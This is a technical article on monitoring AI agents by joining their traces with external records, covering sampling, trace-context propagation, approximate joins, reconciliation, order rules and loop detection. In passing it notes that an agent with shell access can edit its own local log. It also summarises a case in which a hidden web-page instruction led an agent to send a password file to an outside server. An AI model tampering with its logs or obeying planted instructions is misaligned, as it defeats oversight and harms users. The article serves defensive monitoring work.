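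The defaults vary between products and even within one product. Anthropic's documentation for one of its Claude add-ins describes a filter that strips sensitive fields from the traces sent to Anthropic. If a customer sends the traces to its own collector (the server that receives telemetry), the filter doesn't run, and the collector receives prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses. For Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Niemi writes in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* that the export includes full details automatically, while Anthropic's help page says that prompt text, responses and tool inputs are off by default. The default may have changed between the two accounts, so it's worth checking what the collector receives.

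### Sampling

Storing every trace is expensive, so operators often keep a random sample. A sample works well for estimating average response time, but it can ruin a comparison between two systems.

Suppose an agent platform and a payment gateway each handle the same 10,000 sessions, and each keeps a random 10% of its traces. If they choose independently, the chance that both keep a given session is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%:

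| | Independent choice | Shared choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves kept | 100 | 1,000 |
| Agent's half only | 900 | 0 |
| Gateway's half only | 900 | 0 |
| Neither half kept | 8,100 | 9,000 |

If an agent and an external system each keep records of 10% of 10,000 sessions, they store 2,000 session records in total, whether they sample the same sessions or choose them independently. With independent sampling, however, only about 100 sessions have records from both systems. Adding a third system with its own independent 10% sample would reduce the number of sessions recorded by all three to about 10.

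Both systems can make the same sampling decision by calculating it from the trace's identifier. Each uses the same formula to convert the identifier to a number between 0 and 1, and keeps the trace if the number is below 0.1. The decisions match without communication between the systems, provided that both received the identifier. If one system keeps 10% of traces and the other 5%, every trace in the smaller sample is also in the larger one, so 5% of sessions have both halves of the record.

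Independent sampling also creates false contradictions. The gateway has kept 1,000 sessions, but the agent's record is missing for 900 of them, so a rule that treats a missing record as a missing action would raise 900 alarms. The same problem occurs when the payment ledger is complete, because if the agent platform keeps only 10% of its traces, 90% of the payments have no matching trace.

Even a shared sample misses most individual failures. If 20 of the 10,000 sessions contain a double payment, a shared 10% sample keeps two of them on average. The chance that it keeps at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, compared with 18% for independent samples. The shared sample may therefore be enough to discover that the retry code has a bug. To find all 20 double payments, the shop has to keep every record of a call that moves money, but it can sample the rest.

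An operator can also use more information to choose which traces to keep. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that instrumentation should supply at the start of a span because they can matter for sampling, including the operation, provider and model, but the outcome of the operation is not yet known. A system that waits for the whole trace can keep every trace that contains an error, so it would keep the refund session, which contains a timed-out request. This method needs enough memory to hold unfinished traces, and it still discards most silent chains because they contain no errors.

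### Dropped records

Records can also be lost by accident. If the collector is unreachable or rejects the data, the program that runs agents for Anthropic's Agent SDK drops the telemetry and by default reports no error, while the agent keeps working normally. The program sends traces and logs in batches every five seconds, and metrics every minute. If the process is killed, any data recorded since the last send is lost, and even a normal exit allows only a short time to send the last batch.

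These losses are more common in failing sessions because a crash erases the record of the seconds before it. Tracing software generally sends a span only after the operation ends. If the refund agent's process had died during the thirty-second wait, the ledger would show a payment but the trace would contain no refund call, no matter how often the program sent its batches. An operator who sees a payment without a matching call therefore has to consider lost telemetry as well as an unauthorized payment.

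Numbering the records makes some losses detectable. According to Niemi, every event that Claude Code and Cowork export carries a session ID and a sequence number. If events 14 and 16 arrive without 15, the gap shows that a record is missing. Losing the last events of a session leaves no gap, so that loss can be detected only if sessions normally end with a closing event.

### Tampering

Anyone who can write to a log can usually change its existing records. This may include the agent, since an agent with shell access can edit files on its own machine, including a local log. The simplest way to protect records is to send each one promptly to a server where the agent has no write access, although this works only for records already sent.

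A tamper-evident log goes further. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*)

Changing record 5 changes *h*₅, which is used to compute *h*₆, so the recorded hashes no longer match from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them to hide the change, so the operator regularly gives the latest hash to another party. An auditor can then detect changes to any record covered by that hash, but not to records added since.

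The hashes only show that nobody has altered a record since the logger wrote it. The refund agent's log would pass this check because its single line about one refund has not changed since the agent wrote it.

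## How the records are joined

The most reliable way to link two records of the same action is to put the same identifier in both. The agent and the payment service are separate programs that number their records independently, so the agent has to send an identifier with each request and the service has to store it. Engineers call this context propagation.

### An exact join, step by step

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines an HTTP header called `traceparent` for this purpose. Suppose that the refund agent and the payment service both support it. When the session starts, the agent's tracing library generates a random trace ID. When the tool sends its first refund request, the library adds this header:

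```
traceparent: 00-7c1e09d4a2b35f6812ce40b7d98a6f31-9f27c4e1508bd6a3-01
```

| Field | Length | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 2 characters | `00` | version of the header format |
| trace-id | 32 characters | `7c1e…6f31` | the whole trace |
| parent-id | 16 characters | `9f27…d6a3` | the caller's span, here the first POST request (a3 in the earlier trace) |
| trace-flags | 2 characters | `01` | the caller may have recorded this request |

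The payment service stores the trace ID and the parent ID with its ledger entry. If it calls another service, such as a bank, it passes on the same trace ID but replaces the parent ID with the ID of its own span. Each record therefore points to the operation that directly caused it. If a request arrives without the header, or with one the service can't parse, the service generates a new trace ID, and its records are no longer linked to the agent's.

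After the timeout, the tool sends its second request with the same trace ID and a new parent ID. The ledger now contains:

```
refund=rf_501 amount=80.00 key=k-1 trace=7c1e…6f31 parent=9f27…d6a3
refund=rf_502 amount=80.00 key=k-2 trace=7c1e…6f31 parent=31d0…7ca4
```

A query can follow these pointers from the ledger to the request, and from the request to the tool call that contains it:

```sql
SELECT c.call_id, l.refund_id, l.amount
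FROM ledger AS l
LEFT JOIN spans AS s
  ON s.trace_id = l.trace_id AND s.span_id = l.parent_id
LEFT JOIN tool_calls AS c
  ON c.trace_id = s.trace_id AND c.span_id = s.parent_id;
```

It returns two rows, `call_81, rf_501, 80.00` and `call_81, rf_502, 80.00`, so one tool call led to two refunds.

The query compares span IDs as well as trace IDs because the trace covers the whole session. If the agent had made two legitimate refund calls in that session, a join on the trace ID alone would have paired each call with each refund and returned four rows. `LEFT JOIN` keeps ledger entries with no matching tool call, which an inner join would drop. Finding tool calls with no ledger entry requires a second query that starts from the tool calls.

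A matching trace ID doesn't prove who sent a request, because anyone who can reach a public service can put any value in the header. W3C warns that an attacker could forge colliding trace IDs and make the monitoring data unusable. So a join on payments should also check that the request used the shop's credential.

### Passing the identifier through MCP

MCP messages can also travel between two programs on the same machine without HTTP, and then there is no HTTP header. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July, reserves three names for this information in a metadata field called `_meta`. They are `traceparent`, `tracestate`, which holds extra data for particular tracing products, and `baggage`, which holds other named values that should travel with the request. A refund call would look like this:

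```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": {"order": "A-1042", "amount": 80.00},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e09d4a2b35f6812ce40b7d98a6f31-9f27c4e1508bd6a3-01"
    }
  }
}
```

According to the protocol's record of the decision, if some developers wrote `traceparent` and others added the prefix that MCP's metadata normally requires, the server would look for the wrong name and the trace would break.

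The specification defines the format of these fields but doesn't require clients to send them or servers to store them. Library support varies. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the Ruby library delivers the three fields unchanged, and the server's developer has to connect them to a tracing system. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds the fields to outgoing tool calls, but its server-side code covers only servers that run in the same process as the agent. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, ignores the trace ID in `_meta` if it has already received a valid one over HTTP. A proxy that starts its own trace in the HTTP header could therefore cause FastMCP to use the proxy's trace ID instead of the agent's, even if the agent sent its own correctly.

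### What each identifier identifies

The refund has several other identifiers, and they don't all behave the same way when the tool retries:

| Identifier | What it marks | First attempt | Retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session ID | all the work on one task | s-310 | s-310 |
| Trace ID | one connected run | 7c1e…6f31 | 7c1e…6f31 |
| Tool-call ID | one tool call that the model requested | call_81 | call_81 |
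| Span ID | one attempt to send the request | 9f27…d6a3 | 31d0…7ca4 |
| Idempotency key | one intended payment | k-1 | k-2 |

Only the last row is wrong, because the retry should have reused k-1.

In this example the session contains only one trace, but a session can contain several. If the customer came back an hour later with a question about the refund, the agent's software might start a new trace under the same session ID.

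The tool-call ID shows where a retry came from. The tool's own code sent this one, so both attempts belong to call_81. If the tool had instead returned the timeout to the model, and the model had called the tool again, the second attempt would have belonged to a new call, call_82. An idempotency key built from the tool-call ID would therefore have prevented the double refund in the example, but not one caused by the model calling the tool twice. A key built from the customer's original refund request would prevent both.

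*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, has fields for a retry's attempt number, its trigger and the span ID of the previous attempt. If the record of the second POST request included the first one's span ID, an engineer wouldn't have to infer that the two requests were attempts at the same operation.

MCP also gives each request an ID, but this ID is a poor join key because a client may reuse it once the response has arrived. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires the client to resend the call under a new request ID if the connection breaks before the response arrives. If the refund tool ran on an MCP server, the request ID would change on such a retry even in a correct program. The server could recognize the repeated refund only by an idempotency key passed as a tool argument.

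The July specification also removed MCP sessions, along with the header that carried their ID. OpenTelemetry's field for that ID, `mcp.session.id`, is now empty when both sides use the new version. The network connection can't identify a session either, because a client may send requests from unrelated conversations over the same connection. Operators who want to group MCP calls by session have to pass the agent's own session ID.

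### Where the chain breaks

The shop can't make an outside payment company store its trace IDs. W3C even allows a service to restart the trace for privacy reasons, although it asks vendors to keep restarts to a minimum. The shop can still join on an identifier that the payment company keeps for its own purposes. Idempotency keys work better for this than refund IDs, provided that the tool logs each key before it sends the request. Its log would then contain both k-1 and k-2, and both ledger entries would match the same tool call. A join on refund IDs would leave rf_501 unmatched, because the reply containing it never arrived and the agent received only rf_502. The rf_501 entry would then look exactly like a refund that an employee had issued by hand.

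A trace can break inside a company when work passes through a queue. Suppose the agent places refunds on a queue and a separate program pays them later. Unless each queued message carries the `traceparent` value, that program starts a new trace. Batches are harder to trace because a span can have only one parent. If the program pays fifty refunds in one request, that request has fifty causes. Tracing formats handle this with links, which are extra pointers from a span to other spans. A query that follows only parent IDs will miss these links.

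Sub-agents often keep separate records. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so to follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent it reached. The paper notes that passing the trace context over A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, would let the engineer follow the request directly.

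Many systems also log only the account that performed an action, which doesn't identify the agent when several share an account. Giving each session its own short-lived credential would solve this, because the called system would record a different account for each session without any change to its log format.

### Delegated work

Even a complete set of traces may not show whose instructions an agent was following. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) uses "delegation" to mean a lasting permission that a person or service gives to an agent. A delegation can lead to several unconnected traces, for example when the agent starts parallel searches or retries later, and a single trace can contain work done under several delegations.

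In one example, an agent working for one user performs five actions within a short period. It reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. Each action has its own trace, and the records don't show how many tasks the actions belong to. Grouping them by time suggests one task, by tool two, and by trace five.

Mishra and Sharad also prove that nobody can, in general, recover delegations from traces and logs. The proof assumes that no recorded field contains information about the delegation. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because two different assignments would then leave the same records. A shorter example in the paper doesn't work, because its two supposedly different assignments are identical, but the proof doesn't depend on it. The result doesn't show how often a good guess would be wrong, which an operator needs to know.

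One approach places a gateway between the agent and its tools. When a user gives an agent a task, the gateway checks who the user is, creates a delegation ID and attaches it to every tool call made under that task. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the gateway records the new delegation together with its parent, so a query can collect everything that followed from the original instruction. The gateway labels calls without a delegation "unbound", which distinguishes them from calls whose records went missing. A session ID alone would link fewer of these calls, because retries can create several sessions and sub-agents often have their own. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture, would carry similar information in the existing trace and baggage fields.

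Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software, tested how well simpler methods reconstruct delegations. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with trace IDs on only 60–80% of events. The table shows the share of a delegation's events that each method recovered, as a median, with the 5th percentile in brackets:

| Method | Parallel work across tools | Sub-agents | Repeated retries |
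|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ID, or session ID if missing | 6% (3%) | 100% (50%) | 4% (3%) |
| Time window | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (68%) |
| Both, plus user, agent and tool | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

The trace method did well with sub-agents only because the simulator happened to put each of those delegations in a single trace. The figures for the other two methods are less certain because the paper's text assigns the 79% to the combined method. This measure counts only missing events, so a method that put every event of the day into one group would score 100%. Mishra and Sharad write that the simpler methods merge overlapping delegations but don't report how often.

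The gateway recovered every event, but this was guaranteed because its own records were used as the correct answers. The result also excludes the roughly one-fifth of simulated calls that didn't go through the gateway.

They measured the overhead in a small deployment with about 70,000 real tool events. Each record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the added delay was 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. They expect both to rise in production. Questions that had taken 6–14 steps of matching and translation to answer took one to three steps.

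### Approximate joins

If no shared identifier survives, an operator has to match records by other details they have in common, usually the time, the account and the arguments, and may match an unrelated call by mistake.

Suppose that agents make 200 calls a minute to a service, and that the operator matches each external record with any call within 2 seconds on either side. This window is 4 seconds long, so on average it contains

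200 / 60 × 4 ≈ 13

unrelated calls. If the records also contain an account number that takes 10,000 equally likely values, an unrelated call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the right one. The expected number of unrelated matches falls to 13.3 / 10,000, or about 0.0013. That is small for one record, but 200 calls a minute makes 288,000 a day, which would still produce about 380 unrelated matches.

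The account number helps less if some accounts are much busier than others:

| Records match on | Window | Unrelated matches per record |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | ±2 s | 13.3 |
| Time and account, all equally likely | ±2 s | 0.0013 |
| Time and account, all equally likely | ±40 s | 0.027 |
| Time and account, one account makes 5% of calls | ±2 s | 0.035 |
| Time and one shared service account | ±2 s | 13.3 |

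In the fourth row, a single busy account raises the error about 26 times. Almost all of the extra matches involve that account.

Choosing the call closest in time can still match the wrong one. If the true partner is 0.1 seconds away and unrelated calls arrive at random, at an average of 3.33 per second, the chance that none of them is closer is e^(−2 × 3.33 × 0.1), or about 51%. With a gap of 0.01 seconds, the chance is about 94%.

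A narrow window can also miss the matching record. The refund agent wrote its log line at 14:03:12, but the payment service made the first refund at 14:02:42. A window of 2 seconds around the log line would find only the second refund, and the two records would appear to agree. A window of 40 seconds would find both refunds, but it would also include 20 times as many unrelated calls. A better window covers the whole tool call, from 14:02:41 to 14:03:12, plus 2 seconds at each end. It is 35 seconds long and would contain about 0.012 unrelated matches if the join also uses the account number.

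The order number would reduce that further, but the retry repeated every argument, so no argument can distinguish the two refunds. This is acceptable for counting refunds per call, but not when an engineer needs to know which attempt caused which effect.

These figures assume that unrelated calls are independent. Agents that loop and scheduled jobs that start on the hour produce bursts of similar calls, so the real error can be much higher when failures are most likely. An operator can measure this error by hiding the identifier on records that share one and checking how often the approximate join finds the right partner.

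### AgentSight

AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to monitor an agent from the operating system. Because it doesn't change the agent's code, it relies on approximate joins to link the model's instructions to what the machine did.

Traffic between the agent and the model is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight reads the prompts and responses inside the agent's process, at the encryption library functions that handle the unencrypted text. It also monitors the kernel for new processes, opened files and network connections.

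AgentSight then combines three kinds of evidence. It tracks which process started which, so it can trace a command run by a script back to the agent. It looks for actions within 100–500 milliseconds after a model response. It also compares any file name, web address, command or other content in the response with the arguments of the system calls that follow. A second language model checks whether the sequence in the joined record looks suspicious.

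Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by running Claude Code on three programming tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9% longer with it, or 2.9% on average. The paper also presents three case studies. In the first, a hidden instruction on a web page led the agent to send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In the second, AgentSight found an agent that kept repeating the same failing web search. The third followed six coding agents, which sometimes blocked one another by locking the same files.

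The case studies show that the joined record can be useful, but the paper doesn't report how many links were wrong or missing, or how often the second model raised an alarm on a healthy session.

In the refund case, the retry would fall outside the 500-millisecond window because it left the machine thirty seconds after the model's response. The process history would still connect the retry to the agent, but if that process was handling several sessions at once, it wouldn't show which session sent it. Argument matching could identify the session if the order number appeared in something AgentSight captured, such as a command line, but a refund request normally carries that number inside encrypted web traffic instead.

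### Clock differences and late records

Approximate joins also depend on synchronized clocks. If the payment service's clock is three seconds behind, the service records the first refund at 14:02:39, two seconds before the agent called the tool. A rule that requires the effect to come after the call would reject the correct match.

Records that share an identifier can be used to estimate the difference between two machines' clocks. When a client calls a server and waits for the reply, the server's span must fall within the client's. Suppose the client's span runs from 10.000 to 10.200 seconds on the client's clock, and the server's span runs from 13.050 to 13.100 seconds on the server's clock. The server's clock must then be ahead by at least 13.100 − 10.200 = 2.900 seconds and at most 13.050 − 10.000 = 3.050 seconds. Each further pair of spans gives another range, and the true difference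 lies where the ranges overlap. Clocks drift, so the estimate needs regular updates.

Timestamps from two accurate clocks can still differ if they mark different events. A payment ledger might show when the company accepted a refund, when it committed the refund to its database, or when the bank settled it days later. Time zones cause similar errors, especially in exports that omit the zone.

Some records arrive long after the events they describe. If a payment company delivers its ledger once a day, a join that runs every five minutes will find no matching entries for that day's refunds until the ledger arrives. The operator has to decide how long to wait before treating a record as missing. Suppose instead that 99% of ledger entries arrive within a minute. With 10,000 refunds a day, a check after one minute would wrongly report about 100 payments as missing each day. Waiting longer reduces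 these false reports, but it also gives a real duplicate refund more time to reach the customer's bank account.

A system can avoid some of these errors by marking unmatched records as pending until a deadline and running the join again when late records arrive. It needs to select records by event time rather than arrival time, or it could assign a refund made just before midnight to a different day from its tool call.

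### Linking metrics to traces

A metric adds up many requests, so an exact join with a single session is usually impossible. An exemplar provides a partial link. It is one of the measurements behind a metric, stored next to the total with its trace ID. In the text format that Prometheus, a widely used metrics system, can read, the shop's timeout counter might look like this:

```
payment_request_timeouts_total{service="refund-agent"} 5 # {trace_id="7c1e09d4a2b35f6812ce40b7d98a6f31"} 1
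```

The part after `#` is the exemplar. An engineer who notices the five timeouts can use it to open the trace of the refund session, if the shop kept that trace. The other four timeouts have no link in this line, so exemplars are useful for investigating a change in a metric but not for checking every session.

Metrics and traces can also share labels describing their source, such as the service, machine and software version. If timeouts rise in only one version of the refund agent, an engineer can select that version's traces from the period of the rise. This narrows the search but doesn't identify a specific session.

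Adding the session ID as a label to solve this problem would create many new series, because a metrics system stores a separate series of measurements for every combination of label values. With 10 agents, 20 tools and 5 possible outcomes, there are at most 1,000 series. If 10,000 sessions a day each use three tools, a session label adds at least 30,000 new series every day, and most of them receive no measurements after their session ends. The recommendation in the account published by CNCF is to use labels with a limited set of values, such as agent names and tool names, and to keep details of individual sessions in traces and logs.

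### Translating records into one format

Before a query can compare two records, their fields have to mean the same thing. Translation software usually renames fields, converts units and time zones, and maps each system's status values to a common list. Mistakes in translation can look like failures of the agent. If the payment company switches its export from pounds to pence and the software still assumes pounds, an £80 refund becomes £8,000, and a join that compares amounts finds no matching record.

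*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes catching such changes by giving each record format a written description of its fields, permitted values and units, and using a hash of that description as the format's identifier. Any change to the description produces a new identifier, so the translator can stop and report an unknown format instead of misreading the data. This works only if the sender updates the description. If a company started sending pence while still declaring pounds, the identifier would stay the same and the translator would not detect the change.

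A common format can also remove useful distinctions. Mishra and Sharad's gateway maps every operation to one of four basic actions (read, write, share and invoke), although operators can add more. The basic actions make it easy to search across many tools, but issuing a refund and cancelling one could both become "write". Keeping the original record next to the translated one lets an engineer recover the difference.

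Translating records can't add information that the source never recorded. *MAESTRO* found that agent frameworks differ substantially in which signals they expose, change or suppress, even when they all use OpenTelemetry's format. The same workflow can therefore leave different records depending on the framework and model behind it. For example, an empty retry count might mean that there were no retries or that the framework doesn't report them. A translator that fills in zero hides the possibility that retries went unreported.

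Operators can catch many translation errors by tracking the share of external records that match an internal one. If 99% of ledger entries normally match a tool call and the figure drops to 60% overnight, the cause is more likely a changed field than thousands of unauthorized refunds.

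## Rules that compare joined records

Rules are the simplest way to search joined records. A rule is a condition that every healthy session must meet, such as "each reported refund matches exactly one ledger entry". A person writes it from knowledge of how the system should work, so it needs no training data, and an engineer can see from the broken condition what to look at. Some systems, such as the trace detector TraceAegis, learn their rules from past runs instead.

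### Reconciliation

Reconciliation compares what the agent reported with what the called system did. For each finished refund call *c*, let *n*(*c*) be the number of distinct refunds in the ledger that link to *c*. The rule requires *n*(*c*) = 1 if the agent recorded a success and *n*(*c*) = 0 if it recorded a failure. Every refund in the ledger must also link to some call. In pseudocode:

```
for each call in finished_refund_calls:
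    refunds  = distinct refund IDs in the ledger linked to call
    expected = 1 if call.status == "succeeded" else 0

    if count(refunds) > expected:
        alarm("extra refund", call, refunds)
    else if count(refunds) < expected and now > call.end + wait:
        alarm("missing refund", call)

for each refund in ledger with no linked call:
    if now > refund.time + wait:
        alarm("refund without a call", refund)
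```

For the refund that went out twice, the join links rf_501 and rf_502 to call_81. The agent recorded one success, so `expected` is 1 but the refund count is 2, and the code raises the "extra refund" alarm. A fuller version would also compare amounts, since a single refund of £800 instead of £80 would pass a check that only counts refunds.

The code counts distinct refund IDs because one payment can appear as two ledger lines. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank feed receive messages late, twice or not at all. If a settlement message arrives twice, the processor overwrites "settled" with "settled" and shows nothing unusual, while the ledger posts the payment twice. The bank feed also shows two lines, with no sign that they are the same money. Without a stable identifier, a rule can't distinguish a duplicate message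 from a duplicate payment.

Reconciliation can find repeated effects that the agent's final output doesn't reveal. In an experiment in *Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents, researchers crashed an agent just after an external service had committed the third of six stages, before the agent could record it. All 24 runs eventually produced the correct output. Together they required 144 effects, six per run, but the service recorded 174, so 30 were repeats. The agent's own journal couldn't have prevented them all, because it doesn't show whether an unrecorded operation took effect.

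In *Authority at Commit Time*, Salas (2026) tested reconciliation on a small local system. Actions normally went through a central service that recorded them, but in some runs actions bypassed it, eight in total. Comparing the service's records with the external system's journal exposed all eight, with no false alarms among 18 normal actions. Eight cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the method works only if the external journal is complete, which the test didn't establish.

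An operator can also compare the records of two agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated security incident in which one agent blamed a slowdown in content delivery and another blamed a stolen access token. Both agents' reports had passed validation. A rule that compared their stated causes would have found the conflict.

### Records that arrive late

A ledger entry that seems to be missing may just be late. If *N* correct actions happen each day and a share *F*(*t*) of their ledger entries arrives within time *t* of the action, checking for each entry at time *t* after its action raises about *N* × (1 − *F*(*t*)) false alarms a day.

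If agents make 100,000 correct payments a day and 99% of the ledger entries arrive within 30 seconds, a check at 30 seconds raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. Waiting until 99.99% have arrived cuts that to about 10. If another 20 payments a day never reach the ledger, the longer wait raises precision from 2% (20 of 1,020 alarms) to 67% (20 of 30). But if it takes fifteen minutes for 99.99% of entries to arrive, each missing payment goes unnoticed for at least that long.

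The code applies the `wait` delay to missing records but not to extra refunds. Two distinct refunds for one successful call are one too many, and no later ledger entry can change that, so the shop can detect a double payment as soon as the second entry arrives.

If an entry is still missing after 30 seconds, the shop could query the payment company instead of raising an alarm. A thousand extra automated lookups a day are less work than a thousand alarms that someone has to read. The query resolves cases in which the payment went through but the notice was slow or lost. It doesn't help if the payment is still pending.

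In one of Sharma's worked cases, a merchant requests a customer's payment at second 10 and it settles at second 300, but the notices to the processor and the order system never arrive. At second 121, even a direct check of the true event history returns "unknown". From second 300 the check returns "settled", and the bank feed shows the money at second 360. An agent that gave up at second 121 and charged the customer again under a new key would have taken the money twice.

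Waiting can be expensive too. In the benchmark, a hand-written program that refused to do anything irreversible until the outcome was certain reached the right result in 85.4% of episodes. Nearly all its losses came from cases where the outcome arrived after the shipping deadline, and these lost an average of $245 each. The benchmark simulates a merchant's decisions rather than a monitor's alarms, but a monitor's operator faces the same choice between acting early and waiting.

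### Order

Some failures consist of steps that are each acceptable alone but not in the order they occurred. A support agent may need to read customer records and send email, but it shouldn't email someone outside the company after reading a sensitive record unless a person has approved the email. If the agent sends an external email at step *k* and its most recent sensitive read before that was at step *i*, the rule requires an approval at some step *j*, with *i* < *j* < *k*.

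Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give such rules a general form. A policy is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent, *P* is the path of steps it has taken, *s* is the step it proposes next, and Σ is information shared across all agents. An output of 1 means a certain violation. The same inputs always give the same output, so an auditor can reproduce each decision. Ordinary access control usually considers only the agent and the type of action, so it treats an email before the sensitive read and one after it in the same way.

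Their example of an approval policy is looser than the rule above. For a high-risk agent, it returns 1 if the next step is external and the path contains no human approval at all. Consider this invented session:

```
1  human_approval         "send the customer a discount code"
2  read_customer_record   sensitive
3  send_email             external
```

The approval at step 1 satisfies their policy, although it has nothing to do with the record the agent reads afterwards. The stricter rule flags step 3. A program can apply this rule with a single boolean that a sensitive read sets and an approval clears, so it doesn't have to search the whole path each time. The stricter rule would still accept an approval for a different email. To prevent that, the shop could store a hash of the approved text and compare it with a hash of the message in the mail server's log.

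Combining records matters when a violation involves several agents. At a bank, one agent might read confidential details of a deal and then delegate work to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so a rule has to combine their records to find the problem.

Policies can also return intermediate scores. One of the examples divides the highest sensitivity level that the agent has read by the maximum possible level, so an external message after a level-3 read on a 5-level scale scores 0.6. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores as

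*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₘ),

and interpret *v* as the probability that the step violates at least one policy. That interpretation holds only if the scores are accurate probabilities and the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give *v* = 0.65, but if all ten respond to the same risk, the true probability could still be 0.1. The paper acknowledges that many low scores can add up to a block that no single policy would justify, and that the example system's scores are not calibrated probabilities.

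The paper is useful for expressing order rules precisely, but it contains no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how many violations those rules catch. All three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company behind that system.

A policy engine that intercepts each step can stop the email, whereas a rule that runs on logs can only report it afterwards. An operator using another company's agent may get only logs. Both approaches also depend on how finely the records divide the work. If the agent writes a script that reads the customer record and emails it, the framework may record one step called "run code". The database's audit log and the mail server's log would still show the read and the email as separate actions.

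### Repetition without progress

A simple repetition rule flags a session if the agent makes the same call, with the same arguments and the same result, at least *n* times while nothing relevant to the task changes. The last condition is the hardest. An agent that checks every minute whether a parcel has arrived makes identical calls and gets identical answers, yet it is working properly. External records can help, because a new database entry between two similar calls suggests progress.

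George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tested several such rules on an agent system for stock-market questions. They ran 525 questions with each of three system prompts, which produced 1,575 sessions. They labelled 57 of these (3.6%) as "bad cycles", meaning the agent either reached its step limit or kept regenerating information it already had.

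Their best method works in two stages. It first looks for any sequence of at least three spans that appears more than μ + 0.5σ times, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sequence counts in that session. It then converts the outputs of neighbouring spans into vectors and calculates their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds 0.83, the method flags the session.

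| Method | Bad cycles found, of 57 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent links between spans | 25 | 525 | 5% |
| Repeated sequences | 50 | about 115 | 30% |
| Similar outputs | 52 | 267 | 16% |
| Repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 49 | about 30 | 62% |

A single repeat can be enough to cross the threshold for repeated sequences. If a session contains 20 distinct sequences, of which 19 appear once and one appears twice, μ is 1.05, σ is 0.22 and the threshold is about 1.16. This probably explains many of the false alarms that the sequence method produced on its own. The similarity method often scored the price histories of two companies as nearly identical even when they differed substantially. Requiring both a repeated sequence and high similarity removed most of the false alarms and lost only one of the 50 bad cycles that the sequence method had found.

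These results are probably optimistic. George and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it doesn't learn from labelled examples, but they chose the thresholds that worked best on the same labelled sessions they report results for. A new application might need different thresholds. The 57 bad cycles also include sessions that ended with a step-limit error, which would appear in an ordinary error log.

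Engineers can also look for endless loops before running an agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that searches source code for feedback loops that can run costly operations or add to stored data without an effective limit. A cap on an inner agent's turns, for example, doesn't limit an outer loop that keeps sending its work back for revision. Code could still pass this check with a limit that is too high. A cap of 100 calls would have allowed all 86 calls in AWS's calculator example.

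### Agreement between an answer and its sources

A claim-support rule compares the agent's answer with the tool outputs that should support it. When a factual claim cites a source, that source's output must support the claim and contain any number, date or identifier that the claim includes. If a search tool fails and the agent still gives a count, no output supports the claim, so the rule raises an alarm.

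Whether a statement is supported depends on the source it cites as well as its content. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that writes, "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint." A published trial may support the claim about the drug, but the patient's chart doesn't. A checker that pools all the evidence would accept the sentence.

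ProvenanceGuard, a checker for agents that use MCP tools, splits an answer into claims and selects the tool output closest in meaning to each one. A language model trained to compare statements then assesses whether that output supports the claim, and a separate step checks for missing numbers and identifiers. Finally, the program compares the selected output with the source the answer cites.

The rule is explicit, but deciding whether a claim meets it requires learned models. ProvenanceGuard uses a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), trained on 1,597 labelled claims, to make the final decision on whether a claim is supported, so it gives up one of the main advantages of rules.

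Alvarez and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on 361 claims from 40 medical sessions. Language models had labelled the claims, and human experts had reviewed the labels. ProvenanceGuard flagged 138 of the 139 claims that lacked adequate support, but it also flagged 67 of the 222 supported ones, a false positive rate of 30%. It blocks a whole answer if it flags any claim in it, and it blocked 173 answers in the full set of 281 sessions. An automatic repair step made all 173 pass, but in 144 cases by replacing unverified content with a cautious reply that made no factual claims.

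MiniCheck, an existing checker that ignores which source a claim came from, found unsupported claims almost as well as ProvenanceGuard. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 against 0.80, and the difference was not statistically significant. ProvenanceGuard's main advantage is that it can detect claims attributed to the wrong source. It caught all 50 cases in which the researchers had deliberately swapped the source, although each contained one obvious swap. On a harder test with many similar sources, it picked the right source for only 50% of claims.

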